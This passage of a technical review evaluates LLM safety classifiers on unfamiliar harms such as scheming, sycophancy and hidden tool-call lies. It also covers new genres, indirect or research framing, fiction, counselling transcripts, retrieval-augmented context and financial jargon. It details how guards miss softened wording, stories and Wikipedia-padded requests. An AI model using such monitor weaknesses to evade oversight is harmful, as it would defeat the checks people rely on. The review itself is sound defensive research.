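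*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) comes closer to testing new harms alone. Researchers removed four topics from WildGuardMix's training data and trained an 86-million-parameter classifier on the rest. Compared with a classifier trained on all the data, F1 changed by at most 1.3 points on prompts about violence, fraud and disinformation, but fell from 87.3 to 62.2 on copyright violations. All the examples are prompts to a chatbot, so the removed topics had the same general form as the training data. The training data also still included topics related to the first three, such as a second misinformation category, but nothing close to copyright. Classifiers seem to handle new topics well when the topics resemble ones in the training data and the text has the same form. Most of MOOD's sets lack at least one of these similarities.

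### Detectors of unfamiliar input

Feng and colleagues tried to catch more of the failures withheld from training by adding detectors of unfamiliar input. These detectors measure how much a conversation differs from the training data, whether or not it is harmful. A monitor can then flag a conversation that looks unsafe, unfamiliar, or a little of both.

One detector uses perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of T tokens, the usual definition is

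perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to predict the safe training conversations, so text unlike them should have a higher perplexity.

The averaging in this formula can hide a short anomaly. Suppose that in an invented conversation of 200 tokens, 195 had a probability of one in three and five had a probability of one in a thousand. The perplexity would be 3.5, barely above the 3.0 it would be if every token had a probability of one in three. If instead half the tokens had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 5.5, although no single token would be nearly as surprising. Feng and colleagues found this pattern when they looked at individual tokens. Flattery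 raised the perplexity of many tokens in a sycophantic reply, but very few tokens stood out when an assistant lied about a tool. The lie may be an ordinary sentence, such as a confirmation that a playlist now exists, which only the preceding error message shows to be false.

The other detector uses the activations of the guard model itself. The squared Mahalanobis distance of an activation vector z is

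d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

where μ is the average vector for safe training conversations and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 10 and another, unrelated to it, has a standard deviation of 1. A conversation that is 5 away from the average on both is only half a standard deviation out on the first but five on the second, so d² = 0.25 + 25 = 25.25. The distance is large when a conversation is unusual by the standards of the training data.

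Averaging activations over a text's tokens can also hide the difference between familiar and unfamiliar texts. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, give an example with two tokens per text. In familiar texts, the tokens' activations lie near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and in unfamiliar ones near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both pairs average to roughly (0, 0), so no distance calculated from the average can separate them. Their method learns which tokens to weight. They tested it on a news summariser with texts from four unfamiliar sources, using a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar texts. The Mahalanobis distance on averaged activations let through 39.7% of the unfamiliar texts, and the learned weighting let through 4.7%. They did not test safety classifiers, but MOOD shows a similar effect. Averaging the guard's activations over all tokens raised recall by 0.6 points, while using the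 last token alone raised it by 6.8. A guard's training concentrates its verdict in the last token, which may be why using that token works best.

### Combining the scores

A simple weighted sum combines a detector with the guard:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_OOD(x)

The weight λ is necessary because Mahalanobis distances, typically between 50 and 100, are much larger than the guard's scores. With λ = 0.1, an increase in distance from 50 to 100 adds 5 to the total, which could push a conversation over the threshold even if the guard alone scored it as safe. Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar harm at a 1% FPR. They used no unfamiliar conversations to choose it, because that would have invalidated the test. To use both detectors at once, they normalised the two scores and averaged them.

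The next table shows how many percentage points each combination added to the recall of the Gemma 2 9B guard.

| Test set | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | +14.8 | +18.4 | +23.7 |
| Scheming | +8.6 | +10.6 | +14.3 |
| Extreme sycophancy | +8.7 | +3.9 | +10.0 |
| Controlling replies | +5.4 | +5.1 | +7.0 |
| Insecure code | +0.1 | +1.8 | +0.6 |
| Missing tools | −0.5 | +2.1 | +0.1 |
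| Hidden tool calls | −2.7 | +5.7 | −0.6 |
| Average of the seven | +4.9 | +6.8 | +7.9 |

With both detectors, the average rose from 31.3% to 39.2% (the published figures are 38.8% and 45.7%). Most of the gain came on failures that the guard already caught fairly often. On insecure code and the two tool sets, no combination reached 10%. The ranking of the combinations is uncertain, because on the *MOOD Bench Leaderboard* the Mahalanobis detector alone does slightly better than both together. This is mainly because its recall on missing tools is 17.4% there, compared with 2.7% in the paper.

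Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, offer a reason to expect such gaps. A classifier learns features that help with its own task and may ignore others. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. The AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because telling cats from vehicles does not require features that tell cats from dogs. Likewise, a guard trained on MOOD does not need to represent whether a tool call failed. Li and colleagues conclude that the approach is misconceived and that neither larger models nor ensembles fix it. MOOD's results are more favourable to the approach, since the detectors helped on four of the seven sets, but they support the narrower point that distance in a classifier's features is an unreliable sign of novelty.

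Ensembles also did badly in MOOD. Feng and colleagues trained five guards and used the highest score, expecting the scores to differ on unfamiliar conversations. But the scores were highly correlated, so the ensemble behaved much like a single guard. Taking the maximum also raises the scores of familiar safe conversations, so the threshold has to rise too. Average recall fell to 29.5% on Gemma 2 9B, although a Qwen2.5 7B ensemble gained about two points.

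They also tried prompted classifiers, using models fine-tuned to follow general instructions but not on a dedicated safety dataset. The models rated each conversation from 0 to 100 against a written constitution. With Gemma 2 9B, average recall was only 13.6%, because occasional bad ratings for familiar safe conversations forced a very strict threshold. Yet recall on hidden tool calls was 14.7%, higher than for any combination in the table, so a written policy can cover a kind of harm that the labelled examples omit.

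### The cost of flagging what is unfamiliar

To test harmless but unfamiliar conversations, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe ones into Swahili. With the thresholds set as before, the guard alone flagged none of them. It flagged 10.9% with perplexity added, 98.4% with the Mahalanobis distance added, and 97.8% with both.

The same Mahalanobis combination flagged only 1.8% of the insecure code, so distance from the training data is a poor indicator of danger. In effect, a change of language moved the activations much further than a security flaw did.

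The guard's 0% in Swahili gives no information about its recall, because a guard that could not process Swahili, and so never flagged a Swahili conversation, would get the same result. Measuring recall would require harmful Swahili conversations, and MOOD has none.

Adding just 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's reference data cut its false positive rate from 98.4% to 7.6%, still well above the intended 1%, while recall on the withheld failures stayed the same. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can easily remove false alarms once they have confirmed that the flagged text is harmless. This is plausible for a language, which is easy to identify and collect, but the fix is harder to apply to a genre or a profession's jargon, because a developer may not notice that the flagged texts belong together. The fix also makes Swahili count as normal,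 so the detector may no longer flag a harmful conversation in Swahili.

A small amount of unfamiliar traffic can remove most of the detectors' advantage over the guard alone. Suppose that 1% of a company's harmless conversations are as unfamiliar as the Swahili ones. The guard with both detectors would then flag about 2% of all harmless conversations instead of 1%. If the company instead used the guard alone and lowered its threshold until it flagged 2% of familiar safe conversations, the published average recall, which includes familiar harm, would rise from 38.8% to 44.1%, almost as high as the 45.7% with both detectors. At a stricter FPR of 0.5%, the detectors raised the published average only from 33.7% to 35.5%. Detectors therefore make most sense where harmless traffic is uniform, or where someone can review unfamiliar conversations without blocking them.

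The Swahili set is also the only one of MOOD's unfamiliar sets that is harmless. The benchmark has no harmless requests written in the style of its jailbreaks, and no separate set of honest conversations with tool calls or sound code. As with InjecAgent in Fomin's experiment, where every example is malicious, we can't tell how much of the added recall comes from recognising harm and how much from flagging an unusual format.

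### Larger models

Larger guards did better on average, as the next table shows.

| Model | Guard alone | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21.5% | 29.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.0% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 28.5% | 37.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.4% | 27.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.3% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 32.9% | 33.3% |

The smallest Qwen guard with detectors slightly outperformed a guard about 20 times its size without them. Feng and colleagues emphasize this comparison, but the small guard's lead comes mainly from scheming, where its recall was 43.3% against the large guard's 24.8%. The large guard was ahead by 12 points on controlling replies. Even without detectors, the smallest Qwen guard caught more scheming than either of the larger Qwen guards, so larger guards were not better at catching every kind of failure. Without detectors, no guard caught any insecure code.

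With detectors added, the largest Gemma guard did worse than the middle one. Feng and colleagues suggest that the largest guard needed different training settings, since they used the same settings for every size. The rule for choosing λ may also have contributed. Adding perplexity to the largest guard barely changed its recall on any set, which suggests the rule gave the detector very little weight.

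### More varied training data

Commercial guard models are trained on many more kinds of harm than MOOD's training set contains, and this variety alone might help them recognise new kinds. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding some of the withheld sets to the training data and measuring recall on the rest.

A rise in recall could simply mean that two of the sets are alike. Adding hidden tool calls to the training data raised recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%, for example, which is not surprising. The experiment therefore compares two ways of using the same extra data. For the "union", six guards each train on the original data plus one other set, and a conversation counts as caught if any of them flags it. For "all-but-one", a single guard trains on all six other sets together. If variety has a benefit beyond the resemblance between sets, the single guard should do better. The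 results for Gemma 2 9B were:

| Kind under test | Original guard | Union | All-but-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |

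The all-but-one guards clearly beat the union on scheming and hidden tool calls, but on most other kinds of misbehaviour the two were close or the union was ahead. Feng and colleagues conclude that varied training helps with some failures but not reliably. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single guard, however. Each of the union's six guards has its own 1% false positive rate, so together they may flag up to 6% of familiar safe conversations. Varied training probably helps more than the table shows.

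Varied training data also helped more than the detectors did. The all-but-one guards averaged 51.8% on the kind they had not trained on, compared with 39.2% for the original guard with both detectors. Developers who can collect examples of several related failures should probably do that before adding detectors. But the gains depended heavily on the model. Scheming was the only kind on which all-but-one training beat the union for all six models. On hidden tool calls, Gemma 2 9B reached 40.7% with all-but-one training, while the much larger Qwen2.5 32B reached only 0.5%.

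## New genres and ways of framing a request

In MOOD, the kind of misbehaviour was new. A familiar harm can also appear in an unfamiliar genre or be requested for an unfamiliar reason, such as a business project or a research paper. Chat was once an unfamiliar genre because most public datasets of toxic text came from social media. People post opinions there, while they mostly ask chatbots questions or give them instructions.

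### From social-media comments to chat

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, measured how well existing classifiers handled this change. They collected 10,166 messages that people sent to a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna over two weeks in 2023. Of these, 7.1% were toxic. Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments for toxicity, caught 2.7% of the toxic messages at its recommended threshold of 0.7. OpenAI's moderation classifier caught 11.7%. Few of the messages they flagged were non-toxic, so almost all of their errors were toxic messages they missed.

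Perspective's scores still gave some indication of which messages were toxic. In a trial sample, 47 of 48 toxic messages scored above 0.04, while about 60% of the messages in the first main batch scored below 0.04. Part of the failure therefore came from a threshold that suited comments but not chat.

*ExpGuard* compares both services with newer guard models on public benchmarks. The table shows some of the F1 scores it reports on OpenAI's own moderation test set and on ToxicChat.

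| Classifier | OpenAI's test set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 70.5 | 28.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 79.0 | 25.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.1 | 53.7 |
| WildGuard | 72.0 | 70.7 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 74.7 | 72.5 |

Different labelling rules explain some of the fall. According to OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling*, the company's classifier targets the sexual, hateful, violent and self-harm content that its policy prohibits. OpenAI's test set follows the same policy, which gives the classifier an advantage on that test. Perspective had no such advantage, but its F1 still fell by 42 points.

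ToxicChat also counts jailbreaks as toxic, even when their wording is inoffensive. They make up about a quarter of its toxic messages, but OpenAI's classifier caught 10.5% of them, so excluding them would raise its overall recall only from 11.7% to about 12%. Perspective's would rise from 2.7% to about 3%. Counting jailbreaks as toxic therefore explains almost none of the misses. Other differences in labelling may matter more, but measuring their effect would require relabelling ToxicChat under OpenAI's policy.

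Lin and colleagues have better evidence that the training data matters. They trained copies of one small language model on different datasets and tested each copy on ToxicChat. The copy trained on Jigsaw's online comments had an F1 of 28.4, while the copy trained on ToxicChat reached 72.1. The best of the six outside datasets was ConvAbuse, which contains abuse aimed at conversational AI, with an average F1 of 51.6. Its results varied a lot between runs, but the ranking suggests that similarity of genre helps. In ExpGuard's later comparison, WildGuard scored about the same on both test sets, so ordinary chat is now familiar to at least one guard model.

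### Newly written business and research requests

The evidence is less clear on whether current guard models cope with new ways of framing a request. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. The public prompts include 100 plainly harmful requests from JailbreakBench, 700 jailbreaks and 500 harmless messages. Of the new prompts, 47 present a request as research and 28 present it as company business. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points, and Young concludes that it generalised best.

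The two accuracies are not like for like. About 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so a guard that approved everything would score 38% on the first group and 7% on the second. (Young's list of sources implies 43% for the public prompts, but its rows add up to 100 more prompts than the stated total.)

Young also reports each guard's accuracy on all 935 harmful prompts, which lets us work out recall on the new and public harmful prompts separately to within a few points. Qwen3Guard caught 767 of the 935, and it judged 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly. At most ten of those 49 were harmless, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 new harmful prompts, or 29% to 36%. It therefore caught 718 to 728 of the 800 public ones, or 90% to 91%. The table gives the same calculation for six guards.

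| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

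The three strongest guards caught far fewer of the new harmful prompts. But Llama Guard 3's accuracy fell 26 points almost entirely because harmless prompts made up a smaller share of the new test set.

Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B shows no clear fall in recall either, but it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in each group. It explicitly approved 12.5% of all the harmful prompts. Young's software could not read a verdict for about another 38% and counted those outputs as errors. In 11% of its outputs, the guard answered the request instead of classifying it. The small gap in recall between the groups is therefore weak evidence that it generalises well. It also wrongly flagged 26% of the harmless prompts.

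Many of the new prompts are deliberate disguises, so the test mixes unfamiliar framing with evasion. Others look harmless, such as one asking which household chemicals should never be mixed and another asking for a late refund after a death in the family. Both belong to groups in which Young counts an approval as a miss. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely, which shows that they applied the same rule but not that developers had trained the guards on it.

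The categories are also small. Llama-Guard-3-1B did best on the business prompts, catching seven of the 28 (25%). Several other categories have only ten prompts, so one prompt changes a guard's result by ten percentage points. Only ten of the 145 prompts are harmless, which is too few to measure how often the guards wrongly flag ordinary business or research requests.

Llama Guard 3's recall of 22% across all of Young's harmful prompts is far below its results elsewhere. In ExpGuard's comparison, its F1 was 98.9 on HarmBench's requests and 77.0 on WildGuard's test. Young's setup may be partly responsible. When only the template around the prompts changed, ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, although Qwen3Guard's varied by just one point. The choice of prompts may matter as much, since three quarters of Young's harmful prompts are public jailbreaks, and Llama Guard 3 caught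 only 28.9% of jailbreaks in Fomin's comparison.

### Benchmark contamination

Young suggests that the strongest guards did well on the public prompts because of benchmark contamination. A benchmark is contaminated when a model has trained on its test examples or close copies of them. The model can then score well by remembering those examples, so its score overstates how well it will do on new ones. Young acknowledges that the study cannot prove this, because a change of style could produce the same gap.

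Public prompts were still difficult for most guards. Across the ten models, the error rate was between 9% and 28% on JailbreakBench's plainly worded requests, but 55% and 57% on the two collections of public jailbreaks. Qwen3Guard was an exception, with recall that implies it caught at least 618 of the 700 jailbreaks. That result is consistent with training on those jailbreaks or on others in the same style.

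Rewriting known requests is a better way to separate the two explanations. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, started with 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks. A language model rewrote each request so that it existed in indirect, direct and blunt wording. Language models checked that the intent had not changed, and two people confirmed this on a sample. Karne set each classifier's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless chat messages and kept it fixed. The table shows recall for each wording.

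| Classifier | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% |
| Linear probe | 43% | 79% | 94% |
| Attention probe | 45% | 94% | 99% |

Three of the four text classifiers caught at least 94% of the newly written blunt requests. Classifiers that relied mostly on memorized benchmark prompts should have had trouble with these too, so the result counts against contamination as the main explanation, although a rewritten version of a known request is not completely new. It also suggests that Young's new prompts were hard mostly because they didn't state the harm plainly.

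Karne then calculated the average difference between Qwen3Guard's activations for blunt and indirect versions of requests, and added it to the activations for indirect requests without changing their text. The share that the guard flagged rose from 26% to 100%. Adding a difference calculated only from harmless requests raised it to 96%, while adding a random vector of the same size had no effect. Bluntness appears to work as a shortcut, at least in this guard.

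The same shortcut affects the model that the classifiers protect. Google's Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the 647 requests in blunt wording and 340 in indirect wording. It refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer version, and the four text classifiers missed between 153 and 321 of these. With the overall false positive rate held at 1%, flagging a request when either of two classifiers did was never better than using the best single classifier.

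Some of these misses may be reasonable, because a classifier that checks requests has only the softer wording, which someone with a harmless purpose might also use. Two automated graders agreed that Gemma gave at least one harmful answer to 297 of the 344 requests, but they compared the answers with the original requests, not the softer wording. Checking the answers could catch some of these cases, but Karne tested only checks on requests.

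### Retraining on different wordings

Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the rest. The next table shows recall on the indirect requests that Gemma answered, with the FPR on ordinary chat reset to 1% after each round of training. The last column uses XSTest's harmless but alarming-sounding questions.

| Added training data | Recall, indirect | FPR, harmless indirect | FPR, XSTest |
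|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests as first written | 42.2% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| The same, plus safe prompts that resemble harmful ones | 3.5% | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 97.8% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 88.9% | 1.1% | 9.4% |

Training on all three wordings of the harmful requests nearly eliminated the misses, but the guard then flagged 16.1% of indirectly worded harmless requests. It had apparently learned to treat indirectness as a sign of harm. Also training it on harmless requests in the same three wordings removed most of these false alarms and kept recall at 88.9%.

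To reduce false alarms, developers often add safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. Here, that reduced recall to 3.5% when the training data contained no indirect harmful requests. The added prompts came from OR-Bench, a public set of mostly indirect prompts, so the guard seems to have learned that indirect requests were safe. A developer who adds a genre to the training data therefore needs both harmful and harmless examples of it. Even with both, false alarms on XSTest remained well above the original 0.4%.

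### Fiction and verse

Literary genres have had less attention. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 chatbot replies, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them as stories, news or bullet points. A person who labelled the new versions without access to the original labels agreed with them at least 99% of the time. News and bullet points mostly had small effects, but stories changed the results more:

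| Classifier | Harmful missed, original | Harmful missed, story | Harmless flagged, original | Harmless flagged, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

Three of the classifiers flagged fewer replies, both harmful and harmless, so the story form may have lowered their scores overall. Llama Guard 3 flagged slightly more of both. With only 50 replies of each kind, one reply equals two percentage points, so Llama Guard 3's changes amount to one more harmful reply caught and three more false alarms. The larger increases in misses among the other classifiers are harder to attribute to chance. However, the test used chatbot replies rewritten as stories, so the results may not apply to fiction that people write and read.

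The evidence on real fiction is older and less direct. *Kahaani* (2024), which describes a storytelling system for children, tested how well six general language models could judge whether stories from Project Gutenberg were suitable for children. The models approved between 9% and 42% of the unsuitable stories. These errors are labeled false positives in the paper but count as misses in this report. Suitability for children is also a much stricter standard than most guard models apply.

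Classifiers also raise false alarms on fiction. In *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*, Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024) ran OpenAI's moderation classifier on television scripts and episode summaries. Penn Today, a university news site, reports that the classifier flagged even some scripts rated PG. But a PG rating doesn't rule out violence, so a flag may follow OpenAI's rule and still be a nuisance to a screenwriter.

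There appears to be no good public measurement of how safety classifiers handle verse. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) recasts harmful requests in literary and rhetorical styles and finds that chat models comply much more often. But it measures the models' own refusals, and a separate classifier could do better or worse. There is also no large current test of guard models on published fiction with both harmful and harmless examples, which a company building a writing tool would need.

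### Counselling transcripts

Counselling transcripts are full of subjects that classifiers often flag, such as self-harm, abuse and violence. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, ran three classifiers on 258 transcripts. OpenAI's classifier flagged 2% of them, ShieldGemma flagged 1%, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags were for "specialized advice", a category the other two lack, so most of the difference comes from that category rather than from how well each classifier handles transcripts.

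The study also reports recall on harmful counselling and balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of harmless cases that a classifier approves. The false positive rate follows from these two figures:

FPR = 1 + recall − 2 × balanced accuracy

| Classifier | Recall | Balanced accuracy | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 8.6% | 52.6% | 3.4% |
| ShieldGemma | 2.9% | 51.4% | 0.0% |
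| Llama Guard 3 | 34.3% | 50.9% | 32.5% |
| Mistral model trained on counselling data | 51.4% | 58.2% | 35.0% |

Llama Guard 3 flagged harmful and harmless counselling at almost the same rate, so its flags barely helped to tell them apart. The specialised model found more of the harmful counselling but also raised many false alarms. The exact recall figures for three of the four classifiers match 1, 12 and 18 out of 35, so the test may have contained very few harmful cases.

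The label also covers dismissive or otherwise inappropriate remarks by a therapist, which OpenAI's categories don't prohibit, so some of the misses come from a difference in definitions. Adding the label's definition to the instructions may not solve this. When Kim and colleagues gave one system's categories to another, they got no reliable improvement. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested 13 models as safety judges and found that they mostly applied their built-in standards of safety, even when their instructions defined it differently.

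### Requests accompanied by documents

Many chatbots search a collection of documents and add the results to the user's request before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A classifier that checks the combined text may receive a short request with several paragraphs of encyclopedia prose. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) added five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful requests. They tested three versions of Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models prompted to act as classifiers.

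The passages changed 10.9% of the verdicts on average. Most of the changes turned a correct flag into a miss, and the average miss rate rose by 7.3 percentage points. Llama Guard 4 was affected most, changing its verdict on 24% of the requests. 90% of those changes were for the worse, so its recall fell by about 19 points. When the same classifiers checked answers instead of requests, 8.4% of verdicts changed. She et al. examined 150 of these changes by hand and judged 64% to be for the worse.

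On 1,569 harmless requests chosen for their alarming wording, the encyclopedia passages changed about 14% of verdicts, but two thirds of these changes corrected a false alarm. Encyclopedia text therefore seems to push verdicts towards "safe" whether or not the request is harmful. As with the stories, a deployer who measured only false alarms would wrongly conclude that the classifiers had improved.

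A single passage was enough to change many verdicts, and further passages usually added few changes, so length is probably not the main cause. Randomly chosen passages also changed verdicts, so the text need not be relevant to the request. Telling the classifiers to ignore the documents reduced the number of changes in several cases, but for four of the five classifiers, a larger share of the changed verdicts on requests were changes for the worse. Letting gpt-oss-120B reason for longer reduced changes by only 0.5 points on requests and 1.5 points on answers. A deployer can avoid the effect by running the classifier on the request before adding the documents, but would then need a separate check for harmful content in the documents.

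## Technical language in finance, medicine and law

Technical vocabulary can also make a request hard to classify. In finance, a haircut is the amount a lender subtracts from an asset's value to account for its risk. If a bank applies a 20% haircut to $100 of bonds securing a loan, it counts them as $80. *ExpGuard* gives the example of someone who asks for ways to obscure high haircuts in asset valuations. Hiding them would make risky assets look safer than they are. A classifier whose training data contains only the everyday meaning of "haircut" may label the request harmless.

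Researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, and KakaoBank, an online bank, built a guard model called ExpGuard to catch such requests. They also built a dataset to train and test it.

### From 2,646 terms to 58,928 prompts

The team began with about 766,000 Wikipedia page titles on finance, healthcare and law. They removed people, organisations and places, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o pick out the terms that could feature in harmful requests. Three people voted on each remaining term. This left 989 financial, 1,012 medical and 645 legal terms, or 2,646 in total.

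GPT-4o then used the Wikipedia text on each term to write harmful and harmless prompts, ten per term and 26,460 in all. It was told to use technical language instead of openly harmful words in the harmful prompts. The harmless prompts are mostly educational questions.

Three language models from different companies sorted the prompts into 13 categories of harm and one for harmless content. The team kept a prompt only if at least two models chose the same category, then removed near-duplicates, which left 22,182. The test set contains 2,275 of these (964 financial, 771 medical and 540 legal). The training set combines the other 19,907 with 36,746 general prompts from real chatbot conversations and existing safety datasets. Together, the two sets contain 58,928 prompts, many with an answer that has its own label.

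### Jargon, scope and thresholds

The table shows results on the test prompts. Recall and FPR are averages over the three fields. The last column shows recall after resetting each guard's threshold to flag 5% of the harmless prompts.

| Classifier | F1 | Recall | FPR | Recall at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 93.3 | 89.5% | 2.4% | 91.3% |
| WildGuard | 84.4 | 75.3% | 3.2% | 78.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.1 | 58.2% | 9.3% | 50.6% |
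| ShieldGemma | 17.3 | 10.4% | 0.1% | 54.8% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.5 | n/a | n/a | n/a |

OpenAI's classifier scored 0.5, and Perspective, which looks for toxicity, scored 0.3. The paper treats OpenAI's score as a severe limitation in specialised fields, but a plan to hide a haircut falls outside the categories that this classifier covers. The scores are a good reason not to rely on either service to catch fraud or bad professional advice, but they are almost no evidence of whether the classifiers can handle jargon.

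ShieldGemma's low score comes partly from its threshold. At the default setting, it flagged almost no prompts, harmful or harmless. Its recall was slightly higher than Llama Guard 3's at a 5% false positive rate, but well below it at 1% (20.5% against 35.5%). A deployer would need harmless prompts from the same field to find the right threshold, since a threshold set on ordinary chat might be far too strict.

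Llama Guard 3 has a category for specialised advice, so its misses are harder to attribute to a missing category. At a 5% false positive rate, its recall was 50.6% on the technical prompts, compared with an average of 67.6% on five public benchmarks. This gap is the clearest sign in the table that a general guard performs worse on these prompts.

WildGuard's results are more ambiguous. Its training data includes fraud, and its F1 on technical prompts almost equals its average of 84.2 on public benchmarks, but it makes different errors. Its recall was 75% on technical prompts, compared with 92% on the benchmarks, and its FPR was 3%, compared with 18%. At a 5% FPR, it caught 78.2% of the harmful technical prompts, close to its average of 80.5% on four of the five public benchmarks. (On the fifth, Aegis 2.0, it caught only 11.4%.) WildGuard therefore seems to separate harmful technical prompts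 from harmless ones about as well as usual, but with a threshold that is too high for them. The harmless questions may also be easy, because many of them resemble textbook exercises.

Even where recall falls, jargon may not be the cause. The harmful prompts are indirect as well as technical, because GPT-4o was instructed to avoid openly harmful words. In Karne's experiment, indirect wording alone made Llama Guard 3 miss most harmful requests. Rewriting the technical prompts in plain but equally indirect language would separate the two effects, but *ExpGuard* reports no such test.

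### What the domain data contributed

The best evidence on training data comes from an ablation in which the team retrained the guard after removing one part of the training set at a time. The table shows the resulting F1 scores.

| Data removed | Public prompts | Technical prompts | Public answers | Technical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 93.3 | 78.5 | 92.7 |
| Technical items | 85.1 | 85.3 | 77.9 | 92.0 |
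| Real conversations | 84.1 | 93.2 | 77.9 | 92.3 |
| Human-written datasets | 81.3 | 93.4 | 73.9 | 92.3 |

Training ExpGuard without the technical items lowered its F1 on technical prompts by 8.0 points to 85.3, about the same as WildGuard's 84.4. The domain data therefore accounts for nearly all of ExpGuard's 8.9-point lead over WildGuard on these prompts. The drop is too large to be chance, since three training runs on the full data with different random seeds all scored 93.3.

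When ExpGuard trained without the technical items, its F1 on answers fell by only 0.7 points, from 92.7 to 92.0. This score varied from 91.4 to 93.3 across random seeds, so the domain data may have had no effect. Yet ExpGuard beat WildGuard by 15.3 points on answers, a larger lead than on prompts. Unfamiliar jargon can't explain this lead, because ExpGuard kept almost all of it without training on the technical items.

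Much of ExpGuard's lead over WildGuard on answers comes from the guards' different thresholds. Before the thresholds were reset, ExpGuard flagged 6.8% of the harmless answers and WildGuard flagged 1.1%. With both reset to a 1% false positive rate (FPR), *ExpGuard* reports the same recall for both guards, 64.2%. At a 5% FPR, ExpGuard's recall was 86.6% and WildGuard's was 82.0%. On prompts, ExpGuard was still far ahead at a 1% FPR, with a recall of 86.2% against 67.0%.

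The writing style of the answers may matter too. A small, older Mistral model wrote the answers that comply with requests. When the team replaced it with a larger Mistral model and retrained the guard, F1 on technical answers rose from 92.7 to 94.5, but the average on public benchmarks fell from 78.5 to 74.3. The paper suggests the smaller model's style is closer to that of the public benchmarks, many of which contain answers from older or smaller models.

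### Problems with the labels

Some of the guard's eight-point gain on prompts after training on the domain data may be particular to this dataset. The training and test prompts share a generator, a set of instructions and a list of terms. About eight prompts per term remained after filtering, and only a tenth of them went into the test set. If the split was random, almost every term in the test set also appears in the training data.

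A smaller version of ExpGuard, with only 1.5 billion parameters, shows how much this familiarity could help. It scored 89.6 on the technical prompts, higher than any other developer's guard, but averaged 77.9 on public prompts, below Llama Guard 3's 78.9. Training a guard on two of the fields, such as finance and medicine, and testing it on the third would be a harder and more informative test.

The labels had less expert review than the term "expert-annotated" implies. Three bank employees, all co-authors of the paper, checked the financial items, which make up 42% of the test. They agreed closely with the language models, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 on prompts and 0.98 on answers (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect). However, they saw the models' label for each item before choosing their own, which could have raised agreement.

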